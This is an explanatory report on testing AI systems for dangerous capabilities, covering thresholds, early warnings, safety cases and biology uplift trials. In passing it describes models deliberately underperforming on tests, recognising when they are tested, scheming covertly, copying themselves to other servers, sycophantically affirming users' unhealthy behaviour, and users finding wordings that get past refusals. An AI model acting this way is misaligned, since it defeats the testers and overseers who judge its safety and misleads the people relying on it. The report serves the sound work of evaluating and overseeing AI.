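# Testing AI Systems for Dangerous Capabilities Before, During and After Deployment

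## What is tested, at which stages, and in what terms

Dangerous capability testing measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do things that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that develop AI systems do most of this testing, much of it shortly before they release a new system. Government institutes and independent research groups also do some. Most of the systems they test are general-purpose models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions or write software on almost any subject. A model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line can also work through a long task with little supervision, and people then call it an AI agent.

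Test results help developers decide whether to continue training a model, who can use it and what protections to add. Several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to adding protections or holding back a release. Results can also serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

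A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could lead to severe harm if someone misused it or the system used it unprompted. For example, a model with the right tools and instructions might be able to attack a company's network by finding a badly maintained server, writing code to get in and working out where to go next. A model's propensity is how readily it uses an ability it has. If the same model did ordinary office work on ten thousand occasions and broke into a machine that nobody had asked it to touch on two of them, its propensity to attack would be low. Safeguards are protections that stop users from reaching a dangerous capability. The developer might train the public version of the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, and filter what users type and what the model writes back.

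When this model refuses to give a member of the public an attack plan, the refusal is some evidence about its safeguards but almost none about its capability. The model can still produce the plan for anyone who finds a wording that gets past the refusal, or for an employee whose version has no filter. Its low propensity to cause harm also offers little protection against a criminal who already has that intention. Testers therefore need a different experiment for each property. To measure capability, they try to get the model's best performance using prompts, tools, more computation or further training, which is called elicitation. To measure propensity, they give the model a task, let it choose how to do it, and count how often it does something harmful. To measure safeguards, they try to get past them as an attacker would.

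Safeguards are much less effective on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can run their own copy without the developer's filter and can often train the refusals away, so the measured capability is close to what the public gets.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research groups. Developers at the time already tested models for bias, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text, but very few tests covered harm on the scale the paper addressed, which was tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of political and social order. The paper proposed "dangerous capability evaluations" to find out what a model could do, and "alignment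 evaluations" to find out whether it was inclined to do it. It counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. Treating safeguards as a separate category has a practical advantage, because a filter may be outside the model, and a developer can switch it off without changing the model.

They also proposed that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Under this rule of thumb, testers don't have to predict who will use the model and for what, which is the hardest part to know in advance. But the rule leaves out how likely the harm is, so someone still has to judge how much to worry about the dangers that capability tests identify. For example, the rule would put a model that helps vaccine researchers but could also help a poisoner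 in the same class as one built for poisoners.

### The domains

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including weapons, hacking, deception and political strategy. Most testing now falls into five domains.

| Domain | Abilities that testers look for |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Giving usable help with obtaining, making or spreading a biological or chemical weapon |
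| Cyber | Finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving through a network without setting off alarms |
| Autonomy | Carrying out long plans without human help and, in the extreme case, copying itself to other computers and earning the money to run there |
| AI research | Building new AI systems or improving existing ones, including systems with dangerous capabilities of their own |
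| Manipulation | Shifting people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they would not otherwise do |

A domain is too broad to test directly, so testers start from a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. If the threat model concerns a lone beginner, they test whether the system can give patient, practical instruction, since the beginner may not know how to keep a cell culture alive. A government weapons programme already employs people who know that, so it would gain only from a system that could tell them something new.

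The domains also overlap. A model that copied itself to a rented server would need hacking skills, money and the ability to adapt its plan after setbacks. Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous scenarios to combine several capabilities like this. Their list also has situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use. Situational awareness does no damage alone, but it could allow a model to behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

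### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Engineers had methods for checking complicated systems long before general-purpose AI existed. They call these methods testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In *SI measurement and evaluation*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dates its own work of this kind to the late 1960s, when it began measuring automated fingerprint identification. It says it has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems.

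The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and NIST now applies the new term even to its fingerprint work of the 1960s. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in recent US documents an "SI system" may be any AI system. Some federal agencies still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

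NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a proposed international standard, gives the four words in TEVV different meanings. Evaluation is the broadest. It means finding out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, using a defined and documented method. Testing is one such method. It follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure and produces a measurement, such as the number of questions from a fixed set that a model answers correctly. Interviews with users can be part of an evaluation, but they are not tests in this sense. People in the field usually call nearly all of it "testing".

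Verification is an evaluation of whether a system meets its specification, the written requirements for what it should do. Validation is an evaluation of whether the system suits its intended use. Suppose a hospital orders a program that summarises patients' records in under 200 words and never leaves out an allergy. Checking a thousand summaries for length and missing allergies is verification. The program could pass those checks and still be useless to doctors, so validation would involve watching whether doctors on a night shift read the summaries and treat patients better as a result.

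This scheme fits general-purpose models badly, first because nobody writes a full specification of what such a model should and should not be able to do. Its developer trains it and then finds out what it can do. The model in the earlier example may have learned to attack networks while learning to program, though nobody asked for that skill. A developer can write a requirement afterwards, such as that the model must give no serious help with weapons. But a tester then has to decide what counts as serious, for which user and with which weapon, and the results depend on those decisions. NIST accepts that some requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria. It also considers formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, generally infeasible for large models.

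Validation is difficult because it needs a known use. The hospital knows its ward, but the developer of a general-purpose model may have customers in many trades and know nothing about most of them. According to NIST, the developer understands the model but not how people will use it, while the user understands the purpose but lacks the developer's technical insight. Testing the system in parts does not help much either. An engineer can test a pump alone and then the pipework around it, but a large model cannot be divided into parts that can be checked separately, and its behaviour inside a larger product is hard to predict from its behaviour alone.

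The remaining evidence is mostly about likelihoods, and it goes out of date. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one successful attack plan in fifty attempts indicates how often the model succeeds. Whether that rate matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Unlike the hospital's checks, these tests are more conclusive when the model succeeds than when it fails, because a completed attack shows that the model is capable of it, while a failure may be due to a real limit or a poorly written prompt.

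The engineering terms keep their ordinary meaning for the narrower parts of the problem. A developer can specify which requests a filter must block and verify that it blocks them, and a bank can validate a model for one job in one department. NIST's more recent work leans towards this kind of tailoring. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. NIST's first request for comments on the draft was about how to define the four terms. Earlier that year, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

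### The stages

Because no single test can determine whether a model has dangerous capabilities, developers and outside groups test it at several stages, to answer different questions at each one.

During training, developers test whether a dangerous ability is appearing so they can decide whether to continue as planned. Shevlane and colleagues recommended starting earlier, with weaker models that might give warning signs, and then testing the new model at regular intervals as it trains. If the results are worrying, the developer can pause, change the data or the method, or settle for a smaller model. If an unfinished model can't do a dangerous task, that is only weak reassurance, because the finished model may be able to do it.

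A developer's own staff usually work with a model before the public does. Before this internal use, the question is whether the company can safely give the model access to its own code and computers. Shevlane and colleagues raised this question in 2023, using the example of coding assistants for AI researchers. It matters more now that developers have handed more of their programming, and some of their safety work, to AI systems. The filter applied to public use may also be absent inside the company. For the model that can plan a network attack, a propensity of two break-ins in ten thousand tasks is then more worrying, because the nearest network belongs to the developer and may hold the model's own parameters.

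Pre-deployment testing happens before public release, and it is what most people have in mind when they talk about AI safety tests. Testers ask what the model would enable people to do, how well the planned safeguards would hold, and whether the developer should release it in this form. The developer can still change its mind with little effect on anyone outside. But the tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that these settings cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

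Once the system is running, in-deployment testing and monitoring examine what users and the model are doing. Monitoring might reveal an account whose requests look harmless individually but together amount to a break-in. The developer can then close the account or stop an agent partway through a task. Shevlane and colleagues envisaged a gradual release, in which the developer starts with a small group of users and admits more as evidence of safety accumulates.

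Post-deployment work consists of retesting released models and investigating incidents, to find out whether the earlier judgement still holds and, where something has gone wrong, why. A judgement that was sound at release can become outdated when users discover new ways of prompting the model, or when the developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. Findings about an open-weight model may guide defenders and future releases, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

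Rao and colleagues use "post-deployment" more broadly, for the whole period after a system enters at least partial operation, including both live monitoring and later retests. The narrower usage separates live monitoring, which can interrupt an attack, from retesting, which can only inform the next decision. In practice the stages happen at the same time. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks will be training one model while using another internally and investigating complaints about a third.

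### The testers

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the largest share of the testing. Shevlane and colleagues considered this internal testing irreplaceable because a developer's staff know how the model works and can examine it more deeply than outsiders who only send it questions. The usual argument for adding outside testers is that these staff work for a company that wants to sell the model.

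Several governments have specialised bodies. Japan and South Korea each have an AI Safety Institute, as did the UK until February 2025, when it renamed its own the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American body is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though much of its published work still carries the name CAISI. According to NIST's page on the centre, its task is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The examples listed there are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not manipulation. The centre has tested models jointly with AISI and assessed open-weight models from the Chinese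 companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. NIST has announced that the centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

Among the independent groups, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. Apollo Research, in London, mainly tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Neither group has a government's authority, and their access to a model depends largely on what its developer allows.

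## Why testing is treated as the foundation of trust

The argument for testing has five premises. First, nobody can work out what a trained model can do from its design alone. Second, tests can reveal what it can do. Third, weaker forms of a dangerous ability appear before the dangerous form, so tests can give warning. Fourth, the results arrive early enough to act on. Fifth, the people who receive the results do act on them. If all five are true, a developer that tests carefully will learn about a danger before it causes harm and will respond to it. Critics have raised serious objections to each premise.

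### Abilities that nobody designed

An engineer can calculate from drawings how much weight a bridge will bear, but the design of an AI model mostly determines how it will learn. What it learns is stored in billions of numerical parameters that people cannot read the way they read an ordinary program. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that models had repeatedly shown new abilities that their developers had not intended or foreseen.

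Developers can predict some things about a model by extrapolating from smaller ones, studying what the training process rewards, or examining the parameters directly. Shevlane and colleagues recommended doing more of this, but they noted that some abilities appear only above a certain scale and others get worse before they improve as models grow. Prediction can help testers decide what to test, but it is too unreliable to replace testing.

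### What a result establishes

Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. They accept that a success proves the model has the ability, but argue that a failure is not strong evidence that it doesn't, because someone may later succeed with new tools or further training. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws at first, and 71% after other researchers gave it better tools.

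The reasoning can be put mathematically. Let *p*(*m*) be the model's success rate when someone uses method *m*, meaning a particular combination of prompts, tools and training. Testers try a set of methods *T*, which is a small part of the set *A* of all methods that anyone might ever use. They report the best result they got, and

highest *p*(*m*) in *T* ≤ highest *p*(*m*) in *A*

because every method in *T* is also in *A*. The same applies to harmful behaviour. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, because they have examined some situations and users will create others. More testing can raise the bound, but the results don't show how much further it would have to rise. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed that a new version of GPT-4o agreed with users far too readily, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour.

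Even the lower bound applies only to the task that was tested. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the problem. A model that can break into a practice network might also fail against a real one.

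The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that to assess misuse, testers only need to know what attackers could get out of a model, not the most it could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle learn this from tests, if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Testers may have a version of the model that never learned to refuse, for instance, and may be able to train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters.

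Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not governments, at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. They also think the tests of 2024 very likely missed important abilities. If specialists spend months trying to get a usable attack plan from a model and fail, that is evidence that a beginner would fail too, though the evidence weakens as better methods spread.

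They don't think this reply works for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might be better at using its abilities than testers are at eliciting them, or it might underperform on purpose. Further training can bring out a skill that people know how to demonstrate, but testers have no training examples for a kind of attack that nobody has invented.

### From threat model to decision

Before a developer can act on a test, it has to know which result would be bad enough to require action. Suppose its threat model is that someone with general technical skills, but no security training, attacks a water company. The developer concludes that such people can't do this today because they can't find and exploit flaws in the company's software. It then sets a capability threshold at the point where a model would remove this obstacle, for example by enabling the attacker to work as well as a junior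 security professional. The test is a set of exercises on which the developer knows how junior professionals score. The developer decides in advance what it will do if the model reaches that score, such as restricting access or adding filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such arrangements "if-then commitments".

Ideally, the threshold would come from a calculation of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

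*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between *E* with AI and *E* without it. If an attack has several steps that must all succeed, *P* is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones worked. For instance, five steps with a 50% chance each give about a 3% chance overall. A model that made one step certain would double this, and a model that made three steps certain would raise it to 25%. If one step remained almost impossible, however, help with the others would hardly matter, so testers concentrate on the steps where attackers now fail.

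Nobody can estimate these numbers reliably yet. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues had to use their own illustrative values, starting from an estimate that cybercrime causes $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage worldwide each year. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any figure.

Companies have written their thresholds in words, and Anterola and colleagues consider these thresholds ad hoc and hard to compare. OpenAI's threshold for "high" cyber capability describes what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold describes how much harm the model would add, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

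The baseline a company compares its model with also matters. Under many frameworks, companies assess how much risk a new model adds beyond that of AI systems already available. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if the latest is far more dangerous than having no AI at all.

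The link between the tests and the threat models is also often loose. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's own tests, Phuong (2024) called it "very rough". Many of the company's hacking exercises at the time came from puzzles designed for entertainment and training, and the company lacked very difficult exercises near the level where drastic action would be justified.

### Why the alarm comes early

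A developer that waited for a test to show the dangerous ability itself would have no time to prepare. Google DeepMind therefore introduced "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" below the critical level. If a model stays under that threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

The margin between the two levels has to cover several things. Abilities may grow before the next test and while the developer builds protections, and the test itself may understate what the model can do. As a simple formula,

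margin = *g* × (*t* + *b*) + *u*

where *g* is the growth in score per month, *t* is the number of months between tests, *b* is the number of months needed to build protections, and *u* is the understatement. Suppose that scores rise by 4 points a month, tests are three months apart, protections take two months, and the test understates the model by 10 points. The margin is then 30 points, so if the danger begins at a score of 80, the alarm should go off at 50.

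In practice, all of these quantities are uncertain, and the understatement can be large. Phuong reported that scores on most of Google DeepMind's tests rose by about 20% in the two or three months between two Gemini models. A few weeks of extra elicitation work then added roughly another 30%, so a margin that covered only the growth between models would have been much too small.

The early alarm also depends on weaker forms of an ability appearing first. This is plausible for many skills, since a model that can complete half of a network attack will usually come before one that can complete all of it. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has shown that this is generally true. The gap between the warning sign and the danger might be smaller than expected, or one improvement might produce both at once. For example, suppose a model can carry out every step of an attack but keeps losing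 track of its plan. Better memory could turn it from a poor attacker into a good one without any stage in between.

Developers can test more often and measure partial progress. In one method that Phuong described, a person helps the model by choosing the best of several options, and the testers count how much help it needs. Choosing among eight options counts as three bits of help. A model that fails a task in both March and September might need 40 bits of help the first time and 12 the second, an improvement that a pass-or-fail score wouldn't show. Frequent tests that measure partial progress make it easier to notice gradual progress toward a dangerous capability, but they wouldn't warn of a sudden jump.

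Another precaution is to rely less on tests to signal when protections are needed. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before models reach its critical levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" because significant risks may appear below the critical levels.

### Whether results arrive in time and change the decision

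Some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks release is no longer the most important point, because a capable model with goals its developers didn't intend could already cause harm during training or the company's own tests.

The usual answer is to test earlier, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended. They suggested that regulators or industry standards could also set a minimum period for tests before release. Both measures would help with a rushed schedule, but neither makes it easier to contain a dangerous model during testing.

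Even timely and accurate test results are useless if nobody acts on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists ways evaluation can fail, one of which is that other priorities override the results. Capability thresholds are partly a response to this problem, because they get a company to decide what it will do about a result before a finished product and its expected revenue are at stake.

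A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. One version of Anthropic's policy mentioned cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided. A version from February 2026 dropped the category, although the company still tests for it. Barnett and Thiergart expect economic and political pressure for quick, incomplete fixes when a model crosses a threshold. Companies could argue, for example, that the science of testing is too young to justify stopping.

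The people in charge may also not understand the results. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that companies make release decisions under growing time pressure and increasingly rely on documents written with AI. A company may therefore have a safety argument that looks coherent but that none of its staff really understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would follow from it. They worked through an example with a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

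### A safety case built on inability

Safety cases are one way to make such arguments explicit. British nuclear regulation formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain them from the start of development until the system goes out of service. For AI, the simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that a model cannot cause a certain harm even without safeguards.

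*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a safety case covering cyberattacks. Its main threat model resembles the water company example. Each claim in the table depends on the one below it.

| Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | It cannot enable known kinds of attack, and the developer will watch for new kinds | A new kind of attack does its damage before anyone can respond |
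| It cannot make a technical person without security training as effective as an apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure | Analysis of the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| It cannot bring that person up to an apprentice's level on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws | Expert judgement, and trials of how people at each level perform | The exercises differ from real attacks, or the developer picks ones the model is bad at |
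| Its test results were below that level | Scores, records of the tests and independent review | Testers did not get the model's best performance |

The last claim is the easiest to support, since anyone with access can check the scores. The weakest step is from those scores to the claim that the model *cannot* do better, because scores give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to show that they tried hard enough and that the model was not deliberately underperforming. But they assume without support that these are the only important ways a test can understate a model's ability. They also considered deliberate underperformance very unlikely in the models of 2024, which is harder to assume now that some models can detect when they are being tested.

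A real safety case had the same weakness. Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It claimed that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person to do that, and its tests indicated that Gemini fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit. They also judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model was bad at the stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

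The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If an AI system could cause similar damage through one bad change that passed ordinary checks, even a perfect test of its stealth would not show that it was safe. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. Their review took about four person-months, which is a long time for a company that releases new models every few weeks.

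Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that during 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will reliably choose not to cause harm. Capability tests can no longer show that the model is safe, but they still show how much depends on those other arguments.

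### Three meanings of "foundation"

People who call testing the foundation of trust may mean that it is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it should come first.

Shevlane and colleagues held that testing is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers also need a wider commitment to safety within their organisations. Without testing, developers would be guessing at a model's abilities, because they can't read them off its design. Barnett and Thiergart also want testing to continue, though not as "our main way of ensuring AI systems are safe".

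Developers have sometimes come close to treating testing as sufficient, though hardly anyone says that it is. Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers relied largely, whether explicitly or implicitly, on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm. If a company releases a model mainly because it failed tests for dangerous capabilities, the case for its safety depends mostly on those tests.

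The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case object to relying on product tests alone. They point out that the aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries never do this, and say AI companies should also have to show that their processes and organisation are safe. This would help because more tests of the same kind cannot show whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it.

Most company frameworks test a model's abilities first and then decide what protections it needs. Phuong's talk described Google DeepMind's approach this way. Barnett and Thiergart think this order is dangerous if companies wait for a bad result before doing anything. They treat such a result as the latest point at which a company must act, and they would invest heavily in security and watch for signs of misalignment whatever the tests found. This seems right for measures that would be useful anyway.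 But a developer deciding whether to halt training or withhold a product still needs some trigger, and test results are among the few available.

Others would put more weight on society's ability to withstand harm. *AI as Normal Technology* makes resilience central to its policy proposals. Resilience means preparing institutions to limit damage and recover from it, even when nobody foresaw the cause. It also helps against harm from open-weight models, which developers cannot recall, although defenders still need to know roughly what attackers can do.

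A more ambitious alternative is to prove mathematically that a system is safe. David Dalrymple and others, cited by Goemans and colleagues, want to build "guaranteed safe" AI with quantitative guarantees. A proof would avoid the lower-bound problem because it would cover every case its assumptions allow. But NIST considers formal verification generally infeasible for large models, and someone would still have to check the assumptions against the real world.

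## Expert questions and human trials in biology and chemistry

Directly testing whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons would be unsafe, so testers use two substitutes. In a question test, they compare the model's answers to difficult questions with those of specialists. In an uplift study, they compare how well people do on a safer task with and without AI. By 2026, the best models scored more than twice as high as expert virologists on the best-known question test. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, which used models from 2025, beginners with AI completed the main task no more often than beginners without it.

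### Questions written by experts

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. They left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures knowledge that would help with dangerous work but has no questions directly about that work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions require images.

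Each question presents between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI or their colleagues. They averaged only 22%, partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability *q*. If the judgements are independent,

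chance of a fully correct answer = *q*⁵

Someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly would then score 22%, and someone who judges 90% correctly would score 59%. So a model can score more than twice as high as the experts without judging nearly twice as many statements correctly.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model in the original study outscored 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialisms. Newer models score far above the expert average. In September 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. It had recently updated the software that runs the test. With the old software, Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5, at 59% to 56%, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of which model knows more virology.

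UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes the institute's own question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the experts in biology at the beginning of 2024. By 2025 the best biology score was roughly 61%, about 60% higher than the experts' score, and chemistry scores were catching up. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts on questions that combined text with an image and were written the way a beginner might ask for advice.

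AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. Secrecy also makes the scores more reliable, since a model that saw the answers during training, or can look them up, may score well without the skill. Human participants can look up answers too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the tests early.

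Open-ended questions are closer to what a real user would ask, but they are harder to mark. AISI uses other AI models to grade some of its tests. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with three human experts who rated how well models resisted misuse and how usable their harmful answers were. The grader ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts, but its scores were 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. In a comparison between models' answers and experts' answers, some of this excess would cancel out if the same grader marked both. It would not cancel out if the grader gave higher scores to the way AI models write, and Jin and colleagues cite research showing that AI graders favour their own answers.

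A bigger difficulty is knowing what a high score means outside the test. AISI partly addresses this by asking models to write complete instructions for an experiment, marking them out of ten for feasibility, and having some of them tried in a laboratory to check the marks. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024. Anthropic has had less success with a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, but Anthropic plans to drop the test because its marks may not show whether a design would work biologically.

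Some skills are also hard to test in writing. OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 included one on "tacit knowledge", which people gain through practice and find difficult to put into words. A written test can cover only the part that experts have written down.

### Trials on paper

In an uplift study, researchers usually assign people at random to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone, so the groups should differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The threat model determines whether the researchers should recruit beginners or trained biologists. They also need an outcome they can measure, such as correct answers, a workable plan or a finished experiment.

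The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven large companies, Anthropic, had reported such a study by mid-2025. Each group in Anthropic's study had eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

Larger studies of written tasks have since found substantial benefits from AI. In one AISI study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for an experiment with viruses. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions compared with the internet group (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the corresponding figure for the AI group would be 54%.

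Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, some with up to 13 hours allowed. Those with AI access could consult several leading 2025 models and compare the models' answers. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test about pathogens that experts had selected for their potential as weapons, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts without AI scored 31%.

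The table combines Zhang and colleagues' results on the Virology Capabilities Test with Anthropic's later scores for models working alone.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone, 2026 | 58% |

These figures have some limitations. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. A second group of 47, with scientific training and programming experience, did the longer tasks. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. On one long task, the internet group scored slightly higher than the AI group, 58% against 53%. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed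 much of the advantage AI would have provided in finding it.

### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and worked on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in.

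The researchers had registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, in advance, which prevented them from choosing a more flattering one later. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples together so that the people assessing them couldn't tell who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

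The more detailed results showed signs of a benefit. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial, and estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

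AISI reports more positive results from its own internal laboratory studies. It says that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates or details of a comparison group, so these results are much weaker evidence than the published trial. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they managed to grow cells. The link AISI reports may also exist because more determined people both use the model more and work harder at the experiment.

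### Trials with trained biologists

Trained biologists are a concern as well as beginners. In April 2026, Anthropic described a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the instructions for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. The twelve biologists using a version of Claude Mythos Preview without trained refusals averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, and the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced complete instructions, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above the 1.8 mistakes Anthropic would have considered notable.

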